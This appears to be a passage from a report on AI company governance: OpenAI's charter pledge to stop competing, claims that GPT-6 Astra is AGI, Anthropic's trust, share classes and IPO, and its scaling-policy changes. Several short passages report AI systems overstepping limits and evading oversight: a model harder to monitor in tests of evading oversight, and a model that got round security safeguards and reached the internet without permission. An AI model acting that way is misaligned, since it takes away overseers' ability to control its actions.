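Everyone else has to persuade one of these to act. That can work: campaigners' petitions helped bring about the 2025 terms, and California's attorney general has confirmed to Aguilar and Bracy's coalition that an investigation of OpenAI is continuing. The two attorneys general are the strongest outside overseers because neither gains from OpenAI's profits and both can go to court. But they are also elected politicians with many other cases, and California has an interest in keeping the company's jobs and tax revenue. OpenAI promised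 in the memorandum to keep its headquarters there.

The memorandum ends only if OpenAI's nonprofit and California's attorney general both agree in writing, so a later attorney general friendlier to OpenAI could agree to end it.

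## OpenAI's promise to stop competing and its talk of an "AGI era"

In the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), OpenAI agreed to publish its 2018 charter, which contains a promise that could be the most expensive it has made. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI commits to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but it suggested "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

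OpenAI's stop-and-assist commitment is meant to reduce the danger of a last-minute race. The race model by Armstrong and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how much it could help. With three fully hostile teams that know each other's capabilities, and the same settings as before, the chance of disaster is 53%. If the second-place team drops out, the leader only has to stay ahead of the third, and the risk falls to 19%. If the last-place team drops out instead, the risk stays at 53%, because the leader never had to worry about that team. The promise would therefore help most if OpenAI were a close second, which is also when its investors and staff would least want to stop competing.

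### What OpenAI left open

| Wording in the charter | What OpenAI did not settle |
|---|---|
| "Value-aligned" | Whose values count, and whether a company with shareholders or a government laboratory could qualify |
| "Safety-conscious" | Whether to judge a project by its published rules or by its conduct |
| "Before we do" | Whether the rival must be ahead of OpenAI or only near the goal |
| "Better-than-even chance" | Who estimates the odds, and from what evidence |
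| "Success" | Whether the AGI must also be safe |
| "Stop competing" | Whether OpenAI would stop training new models, selling existing ones, or both |
| "Assisting" | Whether OpenAI would offer advice, researchers, chips or money |

Even the two-year trigger is only an example, so OpenAI could choose another. The rival would also have to want the help.

Since the 2025 restructuring, the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee would be the obvious body to judge a rival's odds of building AGI. OpenAI has not said whether leaving a race counts as a "safety and security" issue. If it does, the company's directors would have to ignore what shareholders would lose.

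It is also unclear whether anyone could enforce the promise. Not For Private Gain reads the memorandum as requiring the company to adopt the charter as its working principles. But the memorandum requires OpenAI to "publish" the charter, which is a weaker duty than keeping the promise in it. An attorney general could still fairly object if OpenAI advertised principles it had dropped. The charter was on OpenAI's website in September 2026 with the promise intact, and OpenAI cannot take it down without breaking the memorandum. The campaigners asked OpenAI to confirm the promise in its first annual report on the mission and explain how the company would carry it out.

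### Two newer accounts of the goal

On 26 April 2026 Altman published "Our principles", which lists five: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It leaves out the promise to stop competing. Instead, OpenAI expects periods when it will have to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work".

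Under the charter, OpenAI would stop competing if a trustworthy rival pulled ahead. Altman's principles cover a different case, in which several developers work together on a safety problem that nobody has solved. The charter doesn't address this danger, which could require OpenAI to pause even while it is in the lead. But Altman wrote "expect" rather than promising a pause, and he suggested no trigger for one.

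Altman's main aim in the principles is wide access. He contrasts a future where a few companies control superintelligence with one where people everywhere hold that power. Anyone who agrees with him has a reason to dislike the old promise, since adding OpenAI's researchers and chips to the leading project would concentrate power further. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* points out that he leaves out a third possibility, a market with many competing providers. OpenAI can therefore claim to spread power while remaining a central supplier. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) finds that the principles focus less on a future AGI than the charter did, and more on who benefits from AI now.

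Altman also promised to be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change". He did not say whether the 2018 promise had changed.

Six weeks later, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, listed the company's three main goals in *Built for broad benefit* (2026). The first is to build an automated AI researcher, and they think AI systems may be doing a significant share of OpenAI's research alongside its staff by March 2028. The second is to speed up economic growth and share the gains. The third is to give everyone on Earth "a personal AGI".

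The third goal turns AGI into a product to distribute, since a customer would have a personal AGI much as they have a phone. The first goal is more closely related to the old fear of a race. Altman and Pachocki expect AI that does AI research to set the pace of progress within a few years, so the first company to build it could pull ahead of everyone else. They argue that researchers need such systems to make fast progress on alignment. That is plausible, but the same systems can also build more capable models, and the essay gives no rule for dividing their use between the two.

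Altman and Pachocki concede that the incentives of commercial and national competition "are hard to escape". They propose an international organisation that could coordinate the leading developers and make it possible to slow them down. Such a body could restrain every lab at once, which OpenAI's promise cannot do, but OpenAI cannot create it alone. The company could keep its promise without waiting for anyone except the rival it helped. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that by September Pachocki was also calling for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

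### Has a rival come close enough?

Some rivals' forecasts fall at least partly within the charter's two years. In September Elon Musk expected AI to do all digital work by the end of 2027, about 15 months later. In October Demis Hassabis forecast AGI in two to three years, so only his earliest date fits. Fortune reported in June that Altman expected AI to surpass human intelligence by 2030 and that the heads of rival companies expected it sooner.

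These forecasts are weak evidence that the trigger has been met. People who run AI companies have reason to sound close to success, and Musk and Hassabis were predicting when AGI would arrive, not how likely their own labs were to build it.

The answer also depends on what "success" means. If it means building AGI at all within two years, several labs could qualify, and OpenAI would have to choose which to help. If it means building AGI *first*, the promise would do nothing in a close race, which is the dangerous kind, because the trigger would be very hard to meet. Suppose there is an 80% chance that somebody builds AGI within two years, and OpenAI and two rivals are equally likely to get there first. Each rival has a chance of only about 27%. To pass 50%, a rival would need a better than 62.5% chance of being first if somebody did build AGI.

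The words "before we do" favour the stricter reading, under which no rival has clearly met the condition. Anthropic comes nearest. OpenAI's board discussed a merger with it in 2023, so OpenAI would struggle to call it unfit. Anthropic's models are also about as good as OpenAI's. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives Astra 166 points on an index of AI capabilities and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164. Fable was ahead on software engineering, by 167 to 164.

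OpenAI's talk about AGI strengthens the case. If Astra was AGI in September 2026, a company two points behind surely had a better-than-even chance of getting there within two years. If it was not, Altman still expected to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year, according to an interview that Not For Private Gain cites. A roughly level rival could hardly be far away. OpenAI can no longer say that AGI is too distant for the promise to matter, though it can still say that Anthropic is not ahead of it.

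If OpenAI did decide to help Anthropic, it could do so without a merger. It would keep selling its current models, stop training more capable ones, and offer Anthropic its spare chips and alignment researchers. Its products would soon fall behind, and investors who were covering losses of nearly $11 billion a quarter would have little reason to keep funding it. Employees might leave, as they threatened to do in 2023, and some could join a less careful lab. A full merger would need the nonprofit's written approval and probably the consent of competition regulators, who are usually wary of one large seller absorbing another.

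### The case for and against keeping the promise

Not For Private Gain argues that the promise distinguishes OpenAI's mission from that of an ordinary AI company. An earlier Not For Private Gain letter quotes Greg Brockman making the same distinction: "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". That is easy to say while OpenAI is ahead, but keeping the promise would require a sacrifice. The sacrifice is not a good reason to abandon the promise, because OpenAI wrote it for a time when competition would make it hard to slow down.

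The best argument against OpenAI stopping now is that the industry has changed. In 2018 OpenAI could imagine two serious projects becoming one. If it left now, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and several Chinese companies would carry on, and OpenAI's customers and engineers would go to whoever made the best offer. In the race model, quitting helps only if it widens the leader's lead, which might not happen if the third-placed company gained much of OpenAI's staff and revenue. Quitting could also put one company in charge of AGI. And a rival that wanted OpenAI to quit would have a reason to exaggerate how close it was to AGI.

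These reasons justify rewriting the promise, but not leaving it on the website and saying nothing. OpenAI could ask the Safety and Security Committee to review its rivals every year and publish what evidence would count. If it no longer believes in the promise, it could negotiate its removal with the attorneys general and explain why, which is the transparency Altman offered in April.

### What Brockman said about Astra

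OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and Brockman briefed reporters the same day. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he said AGI had come in bits and pieces instead of the one big moment he had once predicted. "It's not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era," he said, and he thought it reasonable to call Astra the first AGI.

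Greg Brockman said of AGI, "I think we're there", but left readers to decide, as The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reports. When a journalist asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era."

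OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he believed AGI had arrived, but the company made no formal declaration. Some coverage blurred this distinction. The Next Web's headline presented Brockman as stating outright that AGI had arrived, and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) attributed his closing line to the company. This was partly understandable, because he was OpenAI's president and had ended a product launch with the slogan. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia supplies OpenAI with chips, then wrote that "AGI has arrived", according to Information Age.

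Brockman was vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He called AGI "blurry" and said the previous model, Astra itself or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". On a podcast shortly before the launch, Altman called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" and said that declaring it would have no significance, though he also thought it was "close, at least". Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he agreed that AGI was a marketing term. But he thought it still mattered to OpenAI because the company needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money.

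### Astra and the charter's definition

Walsh also said he was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Such failures would count against Astra if AGI had to match the whole range of human abilities. They would matter much less under the charter's definition, which is a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

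The best evidence on autonomy comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November. It reports that in October the company's agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

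Doubling the success rate in seven months is very fast progress, but most jobs last longer than an afternoon. If a project consisted of five such tasks, and success at each was independent, agents with a 46% success rate would finish the project unaided about 2% of the time (0.46⁵). Agents with a 79% success rate would finish it 31% of the time. Agents that notice and fix their own mistakes would do better, and agents are useful long before they can work alone if a person checks each step. Research is also harder than much office work, so agents that score low on it could still score high on bookkeeping.

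Epoch AI, a research group, tested models on its own staff's work, which includes graphic design and planning research projects. In October 2026, the two top-scoring models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In February, AI had failed every task when one Epoch researcher tried to automate his own job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none of six models, including those two, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

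Scoring 65% is different from doing 65% of the job, because an employer who receives a report with a third of the requirements missing still needs someone to finish it. Epoch is one small employer, though, and its researchers are probably harder to match than the typical worker. A model could fall short of them and still outperform people at much of the economy's paid work.

Neither set of results covers physical work, which accounts for a large share of wages. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defined AGI much less strictly, as an AI as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks they can do on a computer. He acknowledged that this leaves out most actual jobs, and he still judged that Fable 5.2, a newer model than September's Astra, only "almost" met the definition.

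On this evidence, Astra did not meet the charter's definition in September, and its successor had not met it by November. OpenAI has also defined AGI as "generally smarter than humans". Brockman's claim fits that definition better, because no agreed test could prove him wrong. Forlini described OpenAI's earlier standard as *all* economically valuable work, which would be much harder to meet than the charter's "most".

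### What reaching AGI would oblige OpenAI to do

Reaching AGI would add very little to OpenAI's obligations. Its payments to Microsoft no longer depend on AGI, and meeting Amazon's reported condition would only bring it money. Under the original structure, the nonprofit would have governed AGI once OpenAI developed it. A comparison published by Not For Private Gain in November 2025 lists this among the safeguards lost in the restructuring. The nonprofit's remaining powers apply to every model, whether or not anyone calls it AGI.

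The charter requires OpenAI to use any influence it gains over AGI's deployment for everyone's benefit and to avoid uses that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power. OpenAI could argue that it meets this duty by selling Astra as widely as possible. The charter does not require it to lower prices, share the model with competitors or stop training a successor.

OpenAI delayed Astra's release and restricted the model's hacking abilities because it had rated those abilities "critical". The decision did not depend on whether Astra was AGI. Tying safeguards to a specific ability makes sense, since testers can check whether a model breaks into a well-defended computer but not whether it has reached AGI, if AGI is a spiritual concept. But a danger may not stop a release if no threshold has been set for it. OpenAI released Astra despite acknowledging that it was harder to monitor in tests of whether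 it could evade oversight, a decline the company called serious, Axios reports.

Reaching AGI would also free OpenAI from its promise to stop competing, because no rival could then build AGI "before we do". The charter has no similar promise for superintelligence, which several companies now name as their goal. OpenAI decides what counts as AGI, and the less demanding its definition is, the sooner the promise expires.

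## Anthropic's trust, share classes and stock market filing

Dario Amodei led research at OpenAI until late 2020, when he, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left over disagreements about the company's direction. They founded Anthropic as a public benefit corporation and sold shares in it from the start, whereas OpenAI had put a charity in charge of a business. In 2023 they added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees would gradually gain the power to choose most of the directors.

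Anthropic's trustees are not also responsible for a charity whose wealth depends on the share price, which avoids one weakness of OpenAI's structure. But two attorneys general negotiated OpenAI's terms and can go to court over them, whereas Anthropic and its investors wrote Anthropic's terms themselves.

### The trustees and the directors they choose

The trust holds a single Class T share, which carries no claim on profits and no vote on ordinary shareholder business. Zinner reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) that the share has allowed the trustees to elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors since February 2026. Filling one of those four seats requires a further approval, and if anyone other than the trustees gives it, the trustees can fill only three seats on their own.

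The trust has five seats, and four were filled in late October, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chair, joined in June, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October.

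Anthropic lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise it wants in trustees, but none of these four made a career in it. Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees, did, but he left in 2024 and now sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety. That may be enough for choosing directors, since the trustees do not review models. But trustees who can't judge a technical safety claim will find it hard to tell when executives are misleading the directors, as OpenAI's board thought had happened to it in 2023.

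Trustees choose their own successors by majority vote. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. Before appointing anyone, they must notify the board's nominating committee, which includes Daniela Amodei. Nasdaq normally requires such committees to be independent, but it exempts Anthropic because the trust controls most of the board, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carries a Reuters report. Advance notice gives the founders time to object, but not a veto.

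The founders also helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, said this could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). He called the selection of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

So far the trustees have not been quick to use their power. Jay Kreps, one of the directors they had chosen, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong (loops, 2026). For more than four months, then, the trust's choices made up only half the board, though it had the right to a majority. Its three remaining directors were Reed Hastings, a cofounder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and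 Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. The other three were the two Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. If the two groups had disagreed, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, would have had the casting vote.

### The investors' way out

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust and its powers, or get rid of it, without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a failsafe and said the required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power, but it didn't publish the numbers.

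With a two-thirds threshold, the founders and a few large funds might together have been able to end the trust, whereas almost any big shareholder could have blocked that with a 95% threshold.

loops looked for the failsafe in the certificate of incorporation that Anthropic amended in September 2026 and did not find it. Under that certificate, anyone who wanted to turn the Class T share into ordinary stock needed the trust's own consent, as well as supermajorities of several classes of shareholders. The failsafe therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October. Anthropic had also kept back a voting agreement that might restrict which directors the trustees can choose.

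### Five classes of shares

Anthropic filed its S-1 on 26 October 2026 and added its third-quarter accounts on 2 November. Its shares began trading on 19 November, and the sale closed the next day. Anthropic and some existing shareholders sold 1.127 billion shares, including extra shares that the banks running the sale had an option to buy, at $83 each for about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of non-voting shares privately. Zinner reports that Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion after costs. The shares ended their second day at $88.91.

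The shares on sale were Class A, one of five classes. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the same five classes as the original filing does.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the total |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Only on certain limited matters |
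| F | A company belonging to seven co-founders | No | 50.1% on general matters |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires it |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |

The big change is Class F, which gives Anthropic's leaders extra votes for the first time, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. The company had to ask its existing shareholders to approve the extra votes. The seven founders who share them are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. Ben Mann is not among them, though Anthropic told Dina (2026) that it was "still fair to refer to him as a cofounder" (*Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*).

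Extra votes for founders are common in technology companies. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, found that 15 of the 31 American technology companies that listed in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Founders' votes usually come with a large shareholding, but Anthropic has separated the two. Each of the seven founders owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price, and together they own about a tenth of the company. They have all pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Lichtenberg notes that Class F would still carry 50.1% of the vote even if they gave away 98%.

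### One vote under the new rules

Suppose a pension fund proposes that Anthropic stop delaying model releases over safety concerns. Every shareholder votes, and the Class A shares split 80% to 20% in favour. Class A carries 49.9% of the total vote, so its holders contribute 39.9 percentage points in favour (0.80 × 49.9) and 10.0 against.

The Class F share carries the other 50.1 points. At least four of the seven founders must agree on how to cast its vote. If they don't, the share follows the Class A vote.

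| What the founders do | In favour | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least four vote against | 39.9% | 60.1% | Fails |
| At least four vote in favour | 90.0% | 10.0% | Passes |
| They cannot reach a majority | 80.0% | 20.0% | Passes |

Four founders can defeat a proposal by 50.1% to 49.9% even if every Class A shareholder supports it. The same split applies when shareholders elect the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Anthropic told buyers in the S-1 that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of votes.

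Suppose instead that the founders want to release a model and the trustees think it too dangerous. The trustees have no vote on the release and no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. They have to act through the four directors they chose. If all four vote against the release, they outvote the other three directors and block it. The founders cannot use Class F to replace the four, because only the trust can remove them. If the four sided with the founders, the trustees could replace them, but the model might be released first.

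The founders' remaining option is to overrule the trust itself. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as allowing this only if enough employees support them.

Employees also decided the outcome at OpenAI in 2023, but they did it by threatening to leave. Anthropic has given its employees a formal vote, which is more orderly and lets them disagree with the founders without resigning. They still have some of the same motives as OpenAI's staff. Class E itself is worth nothing, but many employees also own ordinary shares, which a long delay would make less valuable. But many joined Anthropic because they care about safety, so it is hard to guess how they would vote.

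### Can investors still end the trust?

Using the old failsafe against the trust would probably now require the founders' support, and the opposition would have to come mainly from inside the company. Most of the outside investors' shares that once counted towards a supermajority now carry little or no vote. If the failsafe counts general votes, outside investors cannot reach even half of them, let alone a supermajority. Amazon and Google, with about 28% of the company between them after the offering, hold Class N shares, which carry no general vote. If the failsafe counts ownership instead, investors would have more power, but that would be odd in a company that has just removed their influence over nearly everything else.

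Class F disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have belonged to the founders' company for 90 days. Class T has no expiry date, so the trustees would go on choosing four directors, and the founders would no longer hold a majority of the general vote as a group. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on.

Outside shareholders would also gain, because their votes would then decide the other seats. But directors would serve three-year terms in three groups, with only one group up for election each year. KSL says companies once favoured this structure as a defence against hostile takeovers. An investor who wanted to change the company's direction would have to keep winning elections for years and would still face a majority chosen by the trust.

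For now, Anthropic is well protected from its investors but much less protected from its founders. This arrangement works well if the Amodeis want to be careful and shareholders want speed, but less well if the founders come to believe that Anthropic has to hurry.

### What Anthropic told investors

On the cover of its S-1, Anthropic tells buyers about the duties its directors have because it is a public benefit corporation. These duties mean that the directors may choose to have the company make less money. Some of the cost is already visible in the 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, that Anthropic has put into a fund for public benefit. At the offer price, they were worth about $70 billion, which would otherwise have belonged to the other shareholders.

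Investors will readily pay for safety work when a reputation for safety wins business customers, but they need persuading to accept safety measures that don't help sales, such as holding back a model that customers would buy.

Anthropic's mission and its business are hardest to reconcile in its plan to automate AI research. Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that AI which helps to build better AI is the core of the business plan, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. A week after the first filing, Rijo reports, Anthropic added that it "may imminently meet" its safety framework's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", which would bring in extra safety rules. Shareholders are therefore paying for a milestone that Anthropic considers dangerous enough to need special precautions. If those precautions slow the research, the directors will have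 to decide how much of its commercial value to give up.

Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic plays all this down in the filing. In his reading, the company mentions the possible end of humanity only briefly and in the passive voice, and writes as if getting AI to behave as intended were a fairly ordinary engineering problem. He thinks Anthropic wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as normal as possible to investors, and that it also understates how much it would be willing to give up for safety.

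In Anthropic's defense, its S-1 did warn of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", in words Lichtenberg quotes, and very few companies have told prospective shareholders that their product might cause such harm. An S-1 is also an odd place for a vivid account of extinction, because lawyers write it to protect the company from lawsuits and nearly every risk in it sounds flat. Investors can find Amodei's much blunter essays in a few minutes.

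But his complaint about the willingness to pay for safety is harder to answer, because that willingness is a financial matter that belongs in a document for investors. An investor who expected a normal company with an unusual purpose may feel misled the first time it gives up several billion dollars of sales to make a model safer. Anthropic would then need the founders' votes and the trust's directors to withstand the reaction.

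### The Ben & Jerry's precedent

Fried and Reiter think investors should worry about such people for a different reason. They studied "mission guardians", people who choose their own successors and can override investors to protect a company's mission. Investors can't dismiss them for a bad decision. Nobody can tie their pay to good results either, because benefit to society is harder to measure than profit. Guardians may therefore make decisions that lose investors a lot of money and also damage the mission, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

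They found only three companies with guardians whose mission was sharply at odds with investors' interests from the start: OpenAI, Anthropic and Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker. Mission-minded bodies also control Patagonia and Bosch, but those companies have no outside investors to override. The Hershey Company and Novo Nordisk have outside investors, but their controlling bodies want much the same things as those investors.

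When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to leave Ben & Jerry's with a board of independent directors who could override Unilever to protect the "social mission" and the integrity of the brand. Unilever kept control of operations and finance.

For about two decades, Unilever and the directors of Ben & Jerry's settled their disputes in private. In July 2021, the directors announced over Unilever's objections that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. They thought selling there was inconsistent with the mission. Opponents of the decision boycotted both companies, and several US states sold pension fund holdings in Unilever worth almost $1 billion, according to Fortune (2026). During the long fight that followed, Unilever's chief executive resigned and its market value fell by billions of dollars, more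 than Ben & Jerry's was worth.

The directors didn't get what they wanted either. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently. Before the announcement, the licence could be renewed only with Ben & Jerry's consent, so the directors ended up with less control over those sales than they started with.

Fried and Reiter see OpenAI's failed dismissal of Altman as the same kind of failure. They regard Anthropic as safer because its shareholders could remove the trustees, but they accept that trustees who know this are more likely to do too little.

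### How far the argument holds

Three companies are too few to show how often guardians fail, and Fried and Reiter do not claim that they always will. The Ben & Jerry's directors had held their powers for 21 years before their crisis, and OpenAI's board had overseen outside investors for about four years before its own. Two crises in about 25 combined years is worrying, but the same could be true of many companies with ordinary boards. Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes, but does not say which one.

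Their diagnosis is also open to question, because at both companies the guardians failed when somebody else had the practical power to defeat them. Unilever controlled the business side of Ben & Jerry's and used that control to bypass the directors. At OpenAI, the staff could leave and Microsoft could hire them. The guardians could not enforce their decisions, even though investors could not dismiss them. This supports giving guardians more power at least as well as it supports making them easier to remove. A stronger board at Ben & Jerry's might have cost Unilever just as much but ended the sales the board objected to, which Fried and Reiter would not count as double trouble.

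Anthropic has also changed since they wrote in May, when they thought a supermajority of investors could dismiss the trustees. Now the founders seem to have the main say, along with the employees, and the founders' interests only partly match those of other shareholders. The seven founders own shares worth about $140 billion at the offer price, so they would lose heavily if the trust did something ruinous, but they have promised most of that money to others. Investors who liked the old failsafe now have to trust the founders to use the new one on everyone's behalf.

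Sceptics worry instead that the trust is too weak to matter. They can point to the seat it left empty, the agreements Anthropic kept secret and the lack of any known case of the trust overruling the company. The trust also has less direct power than OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit requirement for Anthropic's executives to refer such a decision to the board. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, but in October its members were Narasimhan and Liddell, neither of them an AI specialist.

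The trust does have some power. Its trustees chose four of the seven directors, which is normally enough to dismiss a chief executive, and the founders need employees' support to overrule the trustees. This power can influence executives even when unused, because they know it exists, but it can also go unused until people forget about it. The lack of a public clash is consistent with either possibility, or with the trustees having mostly agreed with what Anthropic has done.

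None of the share classes address the kind of pressure that Microsoft, which had no vote, put on OpenAI in 2023. Anthropic runs its models on other companies' chips, and five of the seven companies that bought shares privately in November already sell it chips or computing, directly or through partners. Zinner points out that their contracts give them rights that their shares do not, including rights over when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it misses a rent payment. There is no evidence that any supplier has used those rights to influence a safety decision. Anthropic has several suppliers, so it would be harder for any one of them to do what Microsoft did.

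Fried and Reiter add that guardians at only one or two companies would do society little good, because rivals without them would take whatever business they turned down.

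## Anthropic's training delay and the call to slow the frontier

On 30 November 2026, 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Dario Amodei announced that the company would delay pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, by at least six weeks for its next generation of models. The delay risked some sales for the sake of safety, and Anthropic's founders hold enough votes to make that choice. No rule required the delay. Anthropic had once promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind, but it had loosened that promise nine months earlier.

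### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework of its kind, in September 2023. The policy defined levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic promised to pause development and release if a model was about to reach the next level before the safeguards were ready, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on them.

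An Anthropic employee who helped devise the idea of threatening a pause writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the threat was also meant to create urgency. The hope was that a company that had publicly called a model unsafe to train without certain protections would hurry to build them.

The main commitment survived several revisions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described it as a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Critics had already found smaller retreats. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* argued that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 without meeting a requirement from the original policy. Anthropic had discussed the change to that requirement in a marked-up PDF but had not highlighted it in the version history on its website.

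The biggest change came on 24 February 2026 with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which opens with recommendations for the whole industry and puts the company's commitments related to competitors in an appendix. According to the critical essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic no longer promised to hold back a potentially unsafe model if someone else had released one first.

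Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge* reports that Anthropic justified the change by citing the race with its rivals. If an equally dangerous model is already on sale, holding back a second one protects the public much less. But Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too and could have made its promise conditional then, as a critic points out in the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The critic argues that the original text clearly read as unconditional. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, told Axios that the race might not have escalated if companies had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law.

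Anthropic issued four more versions by 8 July. In April it gave the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. It also had to brief the trustees regularly. These changes partly make up for the trustees' lack of technical expertise, but don't let them order a pause.

### From the July letter to the November plan

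In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter to the US government, and the number later reached 1,386. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind's Shane Legg. They asked the government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the ability to slow down later, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

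On 12 September, Amodei called for frontier AI development to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, which alarmed Amodei because he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

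In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about these dangers. He now believed that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies coordinate their pace with government help, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the proposal for outside evaluators.

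Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to the call to slow the frontier. Demis Hassabis also backed it. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI paused some training in August, then delayed training its most powerful models in September after one of them got round security safeguards and reached the internet without permission.

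Meanwhile, Anthropic's own work was speeding up. It let METR study its internal data and interview staff from mid-August to late October. According to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the gain to AI itself.

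On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met a threshold in its safety policy, the point at which AI help doubles the pace of progress. It based this claim on what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that a day earlier the company had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold.

Amodei's second essay followed on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a federal law with five parts:

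- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
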